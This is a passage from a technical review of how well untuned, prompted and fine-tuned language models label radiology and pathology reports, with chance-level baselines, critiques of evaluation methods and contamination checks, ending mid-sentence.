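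Before fine-tuning, GatorTron gave nearly every report the same label within each year, but that label changed between 2021 and 2022. In 2021 it labelled 1% of the non-reportable reports and 2% of the reportable ones as reportable. In 2022 the figures were 90% and 86%. The reports can't have changed that much, because the fine-tuned GatorTron, trained only on reports from 2021, did about equally well in both years. More likely, the classification head had new random weights for the second test. This is a guess, because the paper does not describe how the team got labels from the untuned encoders, but an untrained head would behave this way.

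An untrained head would also explain why some scores differ from 0.5 by more than sampling error. With 20,000 reports, sampling error in balanced accuracy should be well under 0.01, yet GatorTron scored 0.48. A single set of random weights can easily produce a score that far above or below 0.5.

The registry requires a system to catch 98% of reportable tumours, which neither encoder did alone, even after fine-tuning. The team therefore counts a report as reportable if either encoder labels it so. Together, the fine-tuned encoders caught 98% in all three test years and correctly dismissed 89–95% of the non-reportable reports. The registry has used this combination since January 2024, and the team describes the results as similar to those in the tests.

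### Three tasks, and a score of 0.01

*Small or Large?* (Gondara, Simkin and colleagues, 2025) extends the comparison to three tasks at the same registry. The first is again reportability. The second is to assign each report to one of 19 tumour groups, such as breast, lung or lymphoma, with 16,000 reports for training and 2,058 for testing. The third is to assign each leukaemia report one of six histology codes, which indicate the type of cell, with 1,000 reports for training and 447 for testing.

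The team tested RoBERTa, a general-purpose encoder, and two encoders with medical pretraining, PathologyBERT and GatorTron. They also prompted Mistral NeMo, an instruction-tuned generative model with 12 billion weights, but did not fine-tune it. The scores are macro-F1:

| Model | Reportability (2 classes) | Tumour group (19 classes) | Leukaemia histology (6 classes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, untuned | 0.34 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
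| PathologyBERT, untuned | 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| GatorTron, untuned | 0.34 | 0.01 | 0.13 |
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.61 |
| PathologyBERT, fine-tuned | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.60 |
| GatorTron, fine-tuned | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| Mistral NeMo, zero-shot | 0.76 | 0.54 | 0.65 |

A score of 0.01 looks worse than guessing, and it is. But it is about what a labeller would get by giving every report the same label. Suppose that there are *K* classes and that a share *s* of the reports truly belong to the class the labeller always chooses. For that class, sensitivity is 1 and precision is *s*, so F1 is 2*s* / (1 + *s*). The labeller finds no true positives in any other class, so F1 is 0 for all of them. The average over the classes is

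macro-F1 = (1/*K*) × 2*s* / (1 + *s*).

*ELM* (Gondara, Simkin and colleagues, 2025), which describes the system the registry built for this task, breaks down the test set by tumour group. Of the 2,058 reports, 218 concern lung tumours, so *s* is 0.106 and always answering "lung" scores 0.010. Always answering "breast", the largest group with 406 reports, scores 0.017. For eight of the 19 groups, the score from always choosing that group rounds to 0.01. Picking a group at random for each report would score about 0.04, because the labeller would get a few reports right in most groups.

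All three untuned encoders scored 0.01. They may have put nearly every report into one group, as GatorTron did with reportability, but they could also have scored this low by spreading their answers over a few groups and getting most of them wrong.

The histology scores fit the same pattern. With six classes, the formula cannot give more than 1/6, or 0.167, and all three untuned scores are below that. The paper does not give the class sizes. If each encoder always chose a single code, those codes would have to make up about 6%, 14% and 64% of the reports. These shares total less than 100%, so each encoder could have chosen a different code.

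For reportability, the chance level depends on the share of tumours that are reportable. If 36% are, always answering "non-reportable" scores 0.39, always answering "reportable" scores 0.26, and random answers score up to 0.50. The scores before fine-tuning, 0.34 to 0.40, are well within this range.

GatorTron's 0.34 may well come from the same untuned run that the earlier study reported. The 2025 test set has 20,400 reports, exactly as many as the earlier study's 2022 and 2023 sets combined. The earlier per-class figures for those two years also give a macro-F1 of 0.34 if about 36% of the reports were reportable.

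Without any labelled reports, Mistral NeMo did far better than the untuned encoders. Fine-tuned encoders consistently outperformed it on only two of the three tasks, although *Small or Large?* says in its abstract that they did so overall. On leukaemia histology, which had only 1,000 training reports, Mistral scored 0.65, better than fine-tuned RoBERTa and PathologyBERT, and only GatorTron beat it.

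Mistral's 0.54 on tumour groups is also probably too low. *ELM* prompted apparently the same model on the same number of test reports, with all 19 groups listed, and got an F1 of 0.88, compared with an average of 0.87 for a single fine-tuned encoder. These are weighted averages, in which common groups count for more, so one would expect them to be higher than the macro-F1 of 0.54, but the weighting can hardly explain such a large gap. If both of Mistral's scores came from the same set of answers, it would have had to get almost nothing right in the nine smallest groups, which include thyroid and cervix, and almost everything right in the other ten. More likely, the prompts differed. The *ELM* prompt was developed over several rounds with registry experts and explained, for instance, how to tell leukaemia from lymphoma.

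### What did "zero-shot" mean?

In a published review of *Small or Large?*, an anonymous peer reviewer raised the main problem with the untuned scores, writing that masked language models, encoders that learn by filling in hidden words, "are not inherently zero-shot classifiers". The reviewer asked which prompt templates and label words the team had used, and whether they had calibrated the scores. Without these details, the very low scores might reflect poor prompting rather than a limit of the models.

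Gondara and colleagues replied that by "zero-shot" they meant using the encoders as classifiers "out of the box", without fine-tuning. They said they wanted to show that encoders do not work when used this way, particularly in specialised fields. They added some clarifying sentences, and the reviewer was satisfied. The published paper still does not mention a template or any label words for the encoders.

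The reply suggests that the team used an untrained classification head, because they would have had to choose some wording for the model to fill in a blank or compare a report with a label's name. If so, the reviewer was right, and the result was predictable before the experiment.

The experiment does show that a medical encoder with a new classification head is useless as a labeller until someone trains it. A department could download a model called "clinical" or "radiology" and assume it is ready to label reports. The software will label every report, and the labels will not look obviously random.

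But the experiment can't show that the encoder lacks medical knowledge, or that fine-tuning supplied it. Before fine-tuning, RoBERTa, a general encoder, and GatorTron, a medical one, both score 0.34 on reportability and 0.01 on tumour groups. After fine-tuning on the same 1,000 leukaemia reports, GatorTron scores 0.78 and RoBERTa 0.61. GatorTron must have started with some advantage, which could be its medical pretraining, its larger size (345 million weights against 125 million) or both. The earlier scores didn't reveal it because the classification head was untrained.

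A better way to look for such knowledge is to test an encoder on the task it learned in pretraining. *Information extraction from weakly structured radiological reports with natural language queries* describes a test in which several encoders had to predict one hidden token in each of 1,000 sentences from radiology reports. An encoder with no radiology reports in its pretraining was right 14% of the time. After further pretraining on radiology reports, it was right 37% of the time, and RadBERT, pretrained only on radiology text, reached 48%. Predicting a missing word is not the same as labelling a report, but these encoders had clearly learned different amounts about how radiologists write.

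The reviewers also complained that the paper reported no repeated runs with different random seeds, and that outsiders could not check the results without the code or data. The team offered access on request, after a privacy assessment, and removed wording that implied statistical significance. Without repeated runs, readers cannot tell whether GatorTron's 0.13 on histology, the highest of the three untuned scores, was due to chance.

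### Encoders with a described zero-shot method

In *Clinical information extraction for Low-resource languages with Few-shot learning*, Richter-Pechanski, Wiesenbach and colleagues (2024) used encoders to sort paragraphs of German cardiology letters into nine sections, such as diagnoses, medication and findings. For the zero-shot test, the encoder filled in a blank after the paragraph, and some templates put the word "Sektion" (section) before the blank. The general-purpose encoder gbert-base got 7.2% of the 9,675 test paragraphs right, and medbertde, which had medical pretraining, got 28.3%. After fine-tuning with a classification head on the full training set of 39,583 paragraphs, both exceeded 96%.

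Choosing among the nine sections at random would be right 11% of the time, and always answering "findings", the largest section, would be right 40% of the time. Both encoders therefore did worse than a labeller that ignores the text. Gbert's score of 7.2% equals the share of paragraphs in the closing section of a letter, so it may have assigned nearly every paragraph to that section, though the paper does not report this.

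These low scores are better evidence about encoders than the registry scores, because encoders learn by filling in blanks. They still depend heavily on the label words. The method requires each label to correspond to a single token in the encoder's vocabulary, and gbert's vocabulary lacks "Anamnese", the German word for a patient's history and the name of one of the nine sections. In later experiments, Richter-Pechanski and colleagues used software to choose the label words from labelled examples, which are not available in a zero-shot test.

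Sivarajkumar and Wang got a very different result with the same procedure on intensive care notes, where Clinical BERT's F1 reached 0.86. The most common of the ten conditions accounted for only 16% of the notes, so even the worst combination of model and template, with an F1 of 0.43, was far above chance.

One reason for caution is that Clinical BERT had almost certainly seen the test notes during pretraining. According to *Publicly Available Clinical BERT Embeddings* (2019), the developers used the roughly 2 million notes in MIMIC-III without trying to remove those that appear in test sets. They expected the effect to be negligible because there were so few of them. Clinical BERT saw only the text of the notes, not the labels. General-purpose BERT was also well above chance, although its pretraining included no MIMIC notes, so prior exposure cannot explain the whole result.

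The choice of labels may explain more of the difference between the two studies. A note about a patient with dementia probably contains the word "dementia" or words that often occur near it, while a paragraph from the findings section of a letter may contain nothing like the word "findings". An encoder that is good at guessing words from context should therefore do much better on the first task. So a medical encoder can score well above chance before fine-tuning, given a suitable procedure and labels with familiar names.

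### Before and after on radiology reports

The before-and-after results on radiology reports come from generative models, which start out much better than encoders because instruction tuning has already trained them to answer requests. Mansuri, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison of techniques for fine-tuning open-weight models for entity extraction*, tested Gemma-3-12B on 100 head CT reports. The task was to label bleeding inside the skull as acute, subacute, chronic or acute-on-chronic, and a report could have several labels. Macro-F1, here the average of the four positive-class F1 scores, was 0.667 zero-shot and 0.845 after fine-tuning on 2,000 real reports labelled by GPT-4o. Marking every report as positive for all four labels would score about 0.24.

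About three quarters of this gain in macro-F1 came from one label, subacute bleeding, for which only five test reports were positive. F1 for that label rose from 0.471 to 1.000. On acute bleeding, with 40 positive reports, F1 rose only from 0.864 to 0.920. Fine-tuning on 2,000 artificial reports written by GPT-4o, instead of real ones, gave a macro-F1 of 0.645, slightly below the untuned model.

Liu, Lian and colleagues (2025), in *Human level information extraction from clinical reports with finetuned language models*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1 8B on four sets of reports, one of them from prostate MRI. They counted a report as correct only if the model got every field right. For prostate MRI, the fields were the highest PI-RADS score (a 1-to-5 rating of how suspicious a lesion looks) and whether there was a lesion on the left and on the right. The untuned model was correct on 28.5% of these reports,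 and the fine-tuned model on 91.5%.

Under this strict measure, a model can get most reports wrong by consistently misreading one instruction or giving one answer in the wrong format. Llama's 28.5% therefore probably does not mean that it could not understand prostate reports. Two other general-purpose models of similar size, Mistral 7B and Gemma-2 9B, scored 76.9% and 84.6% zero-shot on the same reports.

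A high score on the bone marrow reports in the same study can be misleading. The model had to decide whether a report came from a bone marrow biopsy and whether it showed untreated myelodysplastic syndrome, a disorder of blood-cell production. For 177 of the 218 test reports, the answer was "yes" to the first question and "no" to the second, so a labeller that always gave this pair of answers would be right 81% of the time. Untuned Llama scored 76.6%, which is below this chance level. Fine-tuning raised its score to 89.4%, only about 8 percentage points above chance.

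The difference between an untuned and a fine-tuned score can misrepresent how much the model learned about the task, as *Bug Severity Classification with Fine-Tuned Open LLMs* (2026), a study of software bug reports, explains. In that study, the prompt template, model version and decoding settings all changed along with the fine-tuning. The researchers had also lost the raw answers, so they could not tell wrong answers from badly formatted ones.

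They recommend testing the same model in four ways: zero-shot with unrestricted output, and then zero-shot, few-shot and fine-tuned with the output restricted to the permitted labels. Liu and colleagues came closer to this than most, because they finalized the prompts and answer-parsing scripts before fine-tuning Llama. Mansuri and colleagues' untuned model answered a more detailed set of questions, and the team then merged its answers into the four labels, so the merging could account for part of its lower score.

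### The paired results together

The table below lists these comparisons. The chance levels follow from the class sizes where the papers give them. "At most" marks an upper limit on what a labeller could score while ignoring the text.

| Model | Task | Measure | Chance level | Untuned | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GatorTron, BlueBERT | Reportable tumour, three test years | Balanced accuracy | 0.50 | 0.45–0.565 | 0.94–0.965 |
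| RoBERTa, PathologyBERT, GatorTron | Reportable tumour | Macro-F1 | at most 0.50 | 0.34–0.40 | 0.95–0.97 |
| The same three | 19 tumour groups | Macro-F1 | at most 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.78–0.85 |
| The same three | Six leukaemia codes | Macro-F1 | at most 0.17 | 0.02–0.13 | 0.60–0.78 |
| gbert-base | Nine letter sections | Accuracy | 11% by guessing, 40% with one label | 7.2% | over 96% |
| medbertde | Nine letter sections | Accuracy | 11% by guessing, 40% with one label | 28.3% | over 96% |
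| Gemma-3-12B | Bleeding on head CT | Macro-F1 | about 0.24 | 0.667 | 0.845 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | Prostate MRI | All fields correct | at most 35% | 28.5% | 91.5% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | Breast pathology | All fields correct | unknown | 42.9% | 91.5% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | Kidney pathology | All fields correct | at most 22% | 75.0% | 87.5% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | Bone marrow pathology | All fields correct | 81% | 76.6% | 89.4% |

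Before fine-tuning, all 13 encoder pairs scored near or below chance, where a pair is one model on one task within a study. The least clear case is medbertde, which did better than random guessing but worse than always giving the most common label. Of the five generative pairs, Gemma on head CT and Llama on kidney reports started well above chance, and Llama on bone marrow reports started slightly below it. The published counts are not enough to determine how the other two compared with chance.

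The 13 out of 13 result cannot be used to estimate how often medical encoders fail without fine-tuning, because the table is not a systematic count. Eleven of the 13 pairs come from the same registry, and one of those may appear twice. Four of the 13 involve general-purpose encoders. Researchers who want to show that fine-tuning matters also have a reason to publish poor untuned scores. Clinical BERT's untuned F1 of 0.86 is missing from the table only because Sivarajkumar and Wang did not fine-tune the model on the same task.

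None of the encoder pairs involves radiology reports. The closest result is Smit and colleagues' comparison of a frozen and a fully trained BERT, but both models' classification heads were trained on radiologists' labels, so neither score is zero-shot.

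## Do prompted general-purpose models close the gap?

Prompted general-purpose models mostly close the gap if they are large and the findings are common. With only written instructions, large models often label reports better than CheXbert, an encoder fine-tuned on another hospital's reports. Fine-tuning the large model itself on labelled reports like those in the test set still helps, raising macro-F1 by 0.03 in one study and 0.19 in another. Small generative models, like encoders, do poorly without fine-tuning.

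### Prompted models against older labellers

*Is Open-Source There Yet?* (Dorfner, Jürgensen and colleagues, 2024) compared two OpenAI models and five open models with CheXbert and the CheXpert rules. Anyone can download an open model's weights, so a hospital can run it without sending reports to another company. The main test set was 500 chest X-ray reports from Massachusetts General Hospital. Two medical students labelled each report for 13 findings as "yes", "no" or "maybe", following the CheXpert rules, and a radiologist settled their disagreements.

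The zero-shot prompt was a short description of the task and a template for the model to fill in. In the comparison below, "maybe" counts as "yes", and a finding the report does not mention counts as "no".

| Labeller | Micro-F1 | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.975 | 0.921 |
| Qwen1.5-72B (open) | 0.952 | 0.835 |
| Llama2-70B (open) | 0.950 | 0.832 |
| Mistral-7B (open) | 0.905 | 0.743 |
| CheXbert | 0.885 | 0.755 |
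| CheXpert rules | 0.861 | 0.689 |

The micro-F1 column, which people usually quote, is probably just accuracy. It can't be the F1 of positive findings pooled together, because a pooled F1 always lies between the lowest and highest F1 of the individual findings. CheXpert's micro-F1 is 0.861, but its best score on any single finding is 0.856, so the calculation must have counted correct "no" answers as well. If micro-F1 is accuracy, GPT-4 got about 160 of the 6,500 labels wrong, and a labeller that always answered "no" would also score fairly well.

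The open models compare less well on macro-F1. GPT-4's lead over the best of them grows from 0.023 to 0.086, and Mistral-7B drops slightly below CheXbert. Adding four example reports to the prompt raised Mistral-7B's macro-F1 to 0.844 and Qwen's to 0.875, while GPT-4's stayed about the same at 0.917.

CheXbert did better on the second test set, 450 MIMIC-CXR reports with yes-or-no labels for four findings. Only two of the seven zero-shot models, Llama2-70B (0.878) and GPT-4 (0.909), beat its macro-F1 of 0.854, so the paper's claim that open models consistently outperform CheXbert is too strong.

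Some of the other models' losses on this set came from the format of their answers. Qwen answered "Possible" 30 times for pneumonia, although the prompt did not allow that answer. The team converted all such answers to "no", but converted CheXbert's "maybe" to "yes". The results for Mistral-7B and the larger Mixtral-8x7B are identical to three decimals on every finding, with and without examples, so one of the columns is probably a copying error.

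*From text to structured information securely with AI* (2025), a larger comparison from the University of Bonn by Sebastian Nowak and colleagues, tested 17 open and four closed models and found that the best open models had caught up with OpenAI's. On a public collection of 3,927 manually annotated English chest X-ray reports from Indiana University, GPT-4o had a zero-shot macro-F1 of 0.924 (95% confidence interval 0.879 to 0.959). Two open models, Mistral-Large and Llama-3.1-70B, scored 0.926 and 0.922, and the CheXpert rules scored 0.731. The differences among the top three are small compared with the uncertainty in GPT-4o's score.

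### Many labels per report

Prompting also works on non-chest reports that have no ready-made labeller. *Large language model-based uncertainty-adjusted label extraction for artificial intelligence model development* (Kreutzer, Caselitz and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o on German reports of clavicle, elbow and thumb X-rays. Using a zero-shot prompt, the model filled in a template with 25 to 29 labels, depending on the body part, and marked each one "true", "false" or "uncertain". The test sets had 1,371 reports from Aachen, where the team developed the method, and 900 from Cologne.

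GPT-4o got 98.6% of the 61,488 labels right. The results were almost the same at the two hospitals, which is encouraging because nobody had adapted the prompt to Cologne.

But most of those labels are easy because the correct answer is usually "false". The Aachen thumb reports have 9,825 labels in total, of 25 kinds. The 11 kinds for which the paper gives counts have 339 positives between them, and the other 14 are mostly rare. A labeller that always answered "false" would therefore be right up to 96.5% of the time on these reports, compared with 99.0% for GPT-4o. For the clavicle, the figures are at most 92.8% and 98.8%. GPT-4o was clearly using the content of the reports, but an accuracy of 98.6% makes the task sound harder than it was.

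The share of reports with every label correct is more informative for anyone using a whole row of the resulting table. It ranged from 71% for elbows in Cologne to 86% for thumbs in Aachen. Across all test sets, GPT-4o made at least one error in 24% of reports. It also missed many findings that radiologists had hedged.

Further errors may have gone undetected because a medical student, supervised by a radiologist, made the reference standard by checking and correcting GPT-4o's own labels. A reviewer is more likely to accept a plausible label that is already filled in than to choose the same label when starting from a blank template. The reference standard also departs from the report text in places, because the team used follow-up scans to turn uncertain findings into "true" or "false".

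### Prompted models against locally trained ones

None of these comparisons shows what a department would gain by training a model on its own reports. CheXbert was trained on Stanford reports, so outperforming it on Boston reports is a weaker result than outperforming an encoder trained on Boston reports.

Nowak's team made the more useful comparison, using German chest X-ray reports from their own hospital in Bonn. The collection has 18,500 reports and is not public.

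| Model | Labelled Bonn reports used for training | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | none | 0.748 |
| BERT | 1,000 | 0.867 |
| Mistral-Large | none | 0.916 |
| Mistral-Large | 1,000 | 0.943 |

A general-purpose model given no labelled reports beat an encoder trained on 1,000 from the same hospital, which is probably the best evidence against the view that task adaptation is always necessary. Fine-tuning still improved Mistral-Large by 0.027, and the confidence intervals before and after do not overlap. A department would have to decide whether that improvement justifies the labelling. BERT's gap to the large models shrank as the training set grew, and with 2,000 or more reports it was no longer relevant by the team's criterion.

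GPT-4 had already produced a similar result on pathology reports. In *A comparative study of large language model-based zero-shot inference*, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco labelled 769 breast cancer reports for 12 tasks. They compared four prompted models with three supervised ones, including a BERT model from their own university. Zero-shot GPT-4 had an average macro-F1 of 0.86, compared with 0.75 for the best supervised model, an older type of neural network called an LSTM.

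GPT-4's advantage was on tasks where some categories were rare, which makes sense because a supervised model has few examples of a rare category to learn from in so small a dataset. The other three prompted models did poorly, including the medical model ClinicalCamel, so the result at that point applied to GPT-4, not to prompting in general. Open models have improved since then, and *Comprehensive testing of large language models for extraction of structured data* reports that some of them now match GPT-4 on pathology reports without additional training. Their compressed versions, which fit on a laptop, were not yet good enough.

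### The same models with and without training

*MOSAIC* (Schiavone, Fraccaro and colleagues, 2025) tests nine instruction-tuned models zero-shot, with three labelled examples in the prompt, and after fine-tuning on 535 reports from MIMIC-CXR. Using the same models throughout separates the effect of training from that of size better than the studies above do.

They tested the models on five sets of chest X-ray reports that radiologists had labelled or checked:

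- MIMIC-CXR, 100 English reports with 14 findings
- PadChest-GR, 879 reports from Spain with 49 findings, once in Spanish and once in English translation
- CASIA-CXR, 3,334 French reports with five findings
- DanskCXR, 750 Danish reports, limited to the 14 most frequent findings

The scores below are F1 for positive findings. The last three columns are averages over the four sets other than MIMIC-CXR, so they show whether training on MIMIC-CXR carries over to reports from elsewhere.

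| Model | MIMIC-CXR: zero-shot | Three examples | Fine-tuned | Other four sets: zero-shot | Three examples | Fine-tuned on MIMIC-CXR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3B | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| Llama-8B | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Mmed-Llama-8B | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.82 | 0.44 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Gemma-4B | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| MedGemma-4B | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.88 | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
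| Gemma-12B | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Gemma-27B | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| MedGemma-27B | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Llama-70B | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.76 |

Fine-tuning improved every model on MIMIC-CXR, by between 0.12 and 0.43, and removed the advantage of size. MedGemma-4B rose from 0.55 to 0.88, level with models almost seven times as large. The test set had only 100 reports, so small differences between the fine-tuned models are not reliable, but the gains from fine-tuning are too large to be due to chance.

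The small models did not transfer as well to other datasets. After fine-tuning, MedGemma-4B and MedGemma-27B scored about the same on MIMIC-CXR (0.88 and 0.87), but on the other four sets they scored 0.71 and 0.79. A department that tested both only on reports like the training data would see no reason to pay for the larger model.

Fine-tuning the two 27-billion-parameter models on MIMIC-CXR raised their scores on the other datasets by only 0.01 to 0.02. Giving them three examples from the target dataset raised scores slightly more. On the Danish reports, the same fine-tuning lowered the scores of the three largest models.

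Mmed-Llama-8B did surprisingly badly zero-shot, averaging 0.43 over all five sets, compared with 0.66 for Llama-8B, the model it was built from. Its further training on medical text in several languages should have suited it to this test. Three examples raised its average to 0.63, and fine-tuning raised it to 0.72. On the Spanish reports, three examples raised its score from 0.29 to 0.62. Three reports can't teach a model much Spanish or radiology, so it probably had most of the knowledge already and was failing to follow the instructions or produce the requested format.

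Schiavone and colleagues also trained models on reports from all the collections together. This raised Gemma-12B's average over the five sets from 0.73 zero-shot to 0.92, compared with 0.76 for the best zero-shot model. The improvement is the strongest evidence for adaptation among these studies, and it seems hard to reconcile with the small gain in Bonn.

The models may have improved partly by learning each dataset's conventions. On the French reports, Gemma-12B went from 0.76 to 0.99. Every report in that collection is labelled with exactly one of the five findings. The prompt does not mention this, but a model can easily learn it from 7,677 training reports. The prompt also gives "The cardiac contours are stable" as an example of a *positive* mention, though a model that handles French well could reasonably label it differently. A hospital could put some conventions like these into the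 prompt, but only if someone has noticed them.

### Small generative models need training

A hospital with one ordinary graphics card may be limited to models with a few billion weights, which perform much worse without fine-tuning. Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) confirmed this in *ChestPheNoT*, using three sets of radiologist-labelled reports. They prompted models of several sizes with instructions and one worked example, then fine-tuned the small ones on 22,000 MIMIC-CXR reports. The training labels came from CheXbert, so the fine-tuning required no new manual labelling.

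The table gives micro-F1 for findings that are present. The first test set contains 685 of the 687 reports Smit and colleagues used to test CheXbert. The other two use a different labelling scheme.

| Labeller | 685 MIMIC-CXR reports | 350 MIMIC-CXR reports, other scheme | 200 reports from the US National Institutes of Health, other scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, prompted | 0.179 | 0.292 | 0.203 |
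| Qwen2.5-0.5B, fine-tuned | 0.827 | 0.799 | 0.781 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, prompted | 0.565 | 0.591 | 0.541 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, fine-tuned | 0.842 | 0.813 | 0.846 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, prompted | 0.724 | 0.723 | 0.711 |
| CheXbert | 0.881 | 0.801 | 0.826 |
| CheXpert rules | 0.836 | 0.709 | 0.786 |

Even the prompted 7-billion-parameter model performed worse than the 2019 rule-based labeller on two of the three datasets and only slightly better on the third. The fine-tuned 3-billion-parameter model outperformed the labeller on all three.

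Yu and colleagues also prompted two much larger models, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B. Both scored below 0.842 on the first set, where CheXbert beat them comfortably. On the second set they scored about 0.82 and beat CheXbert. The reports in both sets come from the same hospital, so the reversal probably has more to do with the labels than with how the reports are written. The first set's labels follow the CheXpert scheme, which CheXbert was trained to reproduce, and the second set's do not. It helps to check which labelling scheme the reference standard follows when a study reports that a prompted model beat a trained one, or the reverse.

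*Automated Radiology Report Labeling in Chest X-Ray Pathologies* (Abdullah and Kim, 2025) describes its labeller as a GPT-based large language model, but the model is Qwen1.5-0.5B, which has 464 million weights, and they fine-tuned it rather than only prompting it. On the 687 reports, its average F1 was 0.901, compared with 0.905 for CheXbert and 0.886 for the CheXpert rules. The difference from CheXbert was not statistically significant.

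The study shows that a very small generative model can match an encoder after training, but it provides no evidence about prompting. Yu and colleagues got 0.179 from a prompted model of similar size, which suggests that Abdullah and Kim's labeller would have been useless without fine-tuning.

The study's scoring and training labels make its results harder to interpret. Smit and colleagues reported an F1 of 0.798 for CheXbert on the same 687 reports, while Abdullah and Kim reported 0.905, so the two teams must have averaged differently. Abdullah and Kim's scores seem to include credit for correctly rejecting a label, since all three labellers score at least 0.97 on fractures. It is also unclear where the training labels came from. The abstract mentions expert-labelled reports, but the only expert-labelled MIMIC-CXR reports the paper describes are the 687 in the test set. The rest of MIMIC-CXR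 has labels from the CheXpert rules, and the model most likely learned from those.

### Newer models

*Trends and Trajectories in the Rise of Large Language Models in Radiology* (Al Zaabi, Alshibli and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 67 studies published from 2022 to 2024 and concluded that BERT-type and other specially adapted models were more dependable for classification than general-purpose ones. That was a fair summary of the period, but the weak results it cites for general-purpose models come largely from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on tasks such as cancer staging, where the model has to apply a set of rules as well as read the report.

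Models have since improved on that kind of task. *Evaluating large language models for automated TNM staging from PET-CT reports* tests three generations of ChatGPT on 552 reports. The models had to work out the stage of a cancer from its size and its spread to lymph nodes and other organs. Overall accuracy was 0.60 for ChatGPT 3.5, 0.74 for ChatGPT 4o and 0.82 for ChatGPT 5. Junior radiologists scored 0.77 and took about 90 seconds per report, compared with 8 seconds for ChatGPT 5.

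Prompted models can also replace some of the older automatic labels in public datasets. *Standardizing Longitudinal Radiology Report Evaluation via Large Language Model Annotation* (2026) evaluated labels for whether a finding had improved, worsened or stayed the same since the last X-ray. MedGemma-27B had a micro-F1 of 0.837, compared with 0.785 for the automatic labels that come with the ImaGenome dataset. Most of the gain was on findings that had worsened or not changed.

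Most of the chest X-ray scores in this section come from models released between 2023 and early 2025. The strongest models of late 2026 would probably do better with the same prompts, at least where the older models misread the text. They have less room to improve where the answer depends on a convention that the prompt leaves out. Billing codes are an extreme case. In *Comparison of proprietary and fine-tuned large language models for multi-label classification*, GPT-5 had a zero-shot F1 of 11%, against 70% for fine-tuned models.

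### Could the models have seen the test reports?

Pretraining data drawn from a large part of the internet may include a public test set, a problem called test-set contamination. If the data include the reports together with their labels, a model's high score may partly reflect memorization. Including only the text is less serious, but it could still make those reports easier for the model to process than a hospital's unpublished ones.

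The risk differs between the test sets. Anyone can download the Indiana University reports, so they may well be in the pretraining data of GPT-4o and the open models. MIMIC-CXR is available only under a data-use agreement, and Yu and colleagues kept its reports on their own computers for that reason, though copies could still have leaked. The reports from Massachusetts General Hospital, Bonn, Aachen and Cologne were private.

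Contamination does not seem to explain the main results, because the models did about as well on private reports as on public ones:

| Model | Public or shared reports, macro-F1 | Private reports, macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (Dorfner and colleagues) | 0.909 | 0.921 |
| Mistral-Large (Nowak's team) | 0.926 | 0.916 |

This is only a rough check. The lists of findings differ in the first row and the languages differ in the second, so a difference in difficulty could hide a small benefit from contamination, though a large benefit would probably show. Some researchers now design tests to limit contamination from the start, as in *An Automated, Contamination-Controlled VQA Benchmark for Evaluating Vision-Language Models*, although that test uses scans, not reports.

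Public collections also contain many repeated reports, as radiologists often use the same sentences for normal X-rays. *Multimodal Error Detection in Chest X-ray Reports* (2026) mentions a set of 3,599 reports with only 2,842 distinct texts, so at least a fifth of the reports were word-for-word copies of others. If a test set contains many copies of an easy normal report, a labeller that gets it right receives credit for every copy. Copies that appear in both the training and test data also give fine-tuned models an advantage over prompted models.

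### How many prompts did the researchers try?

As Posada and colleagues did, some of these studies tried several prompts before choosing one. Dorfner and colleagues compared theirs on a development set of 100 reports. *Automated Labelling of Radiology Reports with LLMs* describes a study of ankle fractures that tested 31 prompts.

Researchers can avoid overstating a prompt's performance by choosing it on one set of reports and testing it on another. *Out of the Box LLMs Flag Critical Radiology Findings* used 50 reports to choose the prompt, 125 others for testing and a further 180 chest X-ray reports from an outside collection. The chosen prompt included five labelled examples.

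On the 125 reports, GPT-4 identified critical findings with 90.1% precision and 86.9% recall, according to Imaging Technology News (2025). On the outside reports, precision fell to 82.6% and recall rose to 98.3%. The prompt was not worse overall, but a hospital that had planned its staffing around the first results would have expected too few false alarms and too many missed cases.

Writing prompts for one model first can also bias a comparison. Dorfner and colleagues wrote their prompts for GPT-4 and later adjusted them to work with the other models, which they acknowledge may have helped GPT-4. Its actual lead over the open models in 2024 may therefore have been smaller than the measured lead.

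### Simplified labels and rare findings

Reducing the labels to yes or no makes the task easier in most cases. When "maybe" counts as "yes", a model is not penalised for labelling a possible pneumonia as definite. Dorfner and colleagues also scored the three answers separately, using prompts with examples and Cohen's kappa. GPT-4 kept its lead on this harder version, with an average kappa of 0.856 compared with CheXbert's 0.663. But GPT-4's kappa was much lower for lung lesions (0.653) than for pneumothorax (0.973).

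A single report can also change the scores for rare findings a lot. The MIMIC-CXR set in the same study had only ten reports with a pneumothorax. GPT-4's F1 for that finding was 0.941 zero-shot, which means eight correct answers and one mistake. Its F1 rose to 1.0 with two examples in the prompt, a difference of one fewer mistake.

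## Does medical pretraining help, and at what stage?

Medical pretraining could make a model usable on a clinical task without task training, or it could make later fine-tuning work better or with fewer labelled reports. There is little good evidence for the first benefit. The second is real but often small, and it is largest when labelled reports are scarce and the pretraining text resembles the reports that the model will label.

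### Pretraining on one hospital system's notes

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations*, looked for both benefits in Lang1, a family of generative models with 100 million to 7 billion weights. They pretrained Lang1 from scratch on 80 billion tokens of clinical text mixed with 627 billion tokens of internet text. The clinical text came from NYU Langone Health, a hospital system in New York, and included radiology and pathology reports. The team then gave the models notes from the same system, with a multiple-choice question about each:

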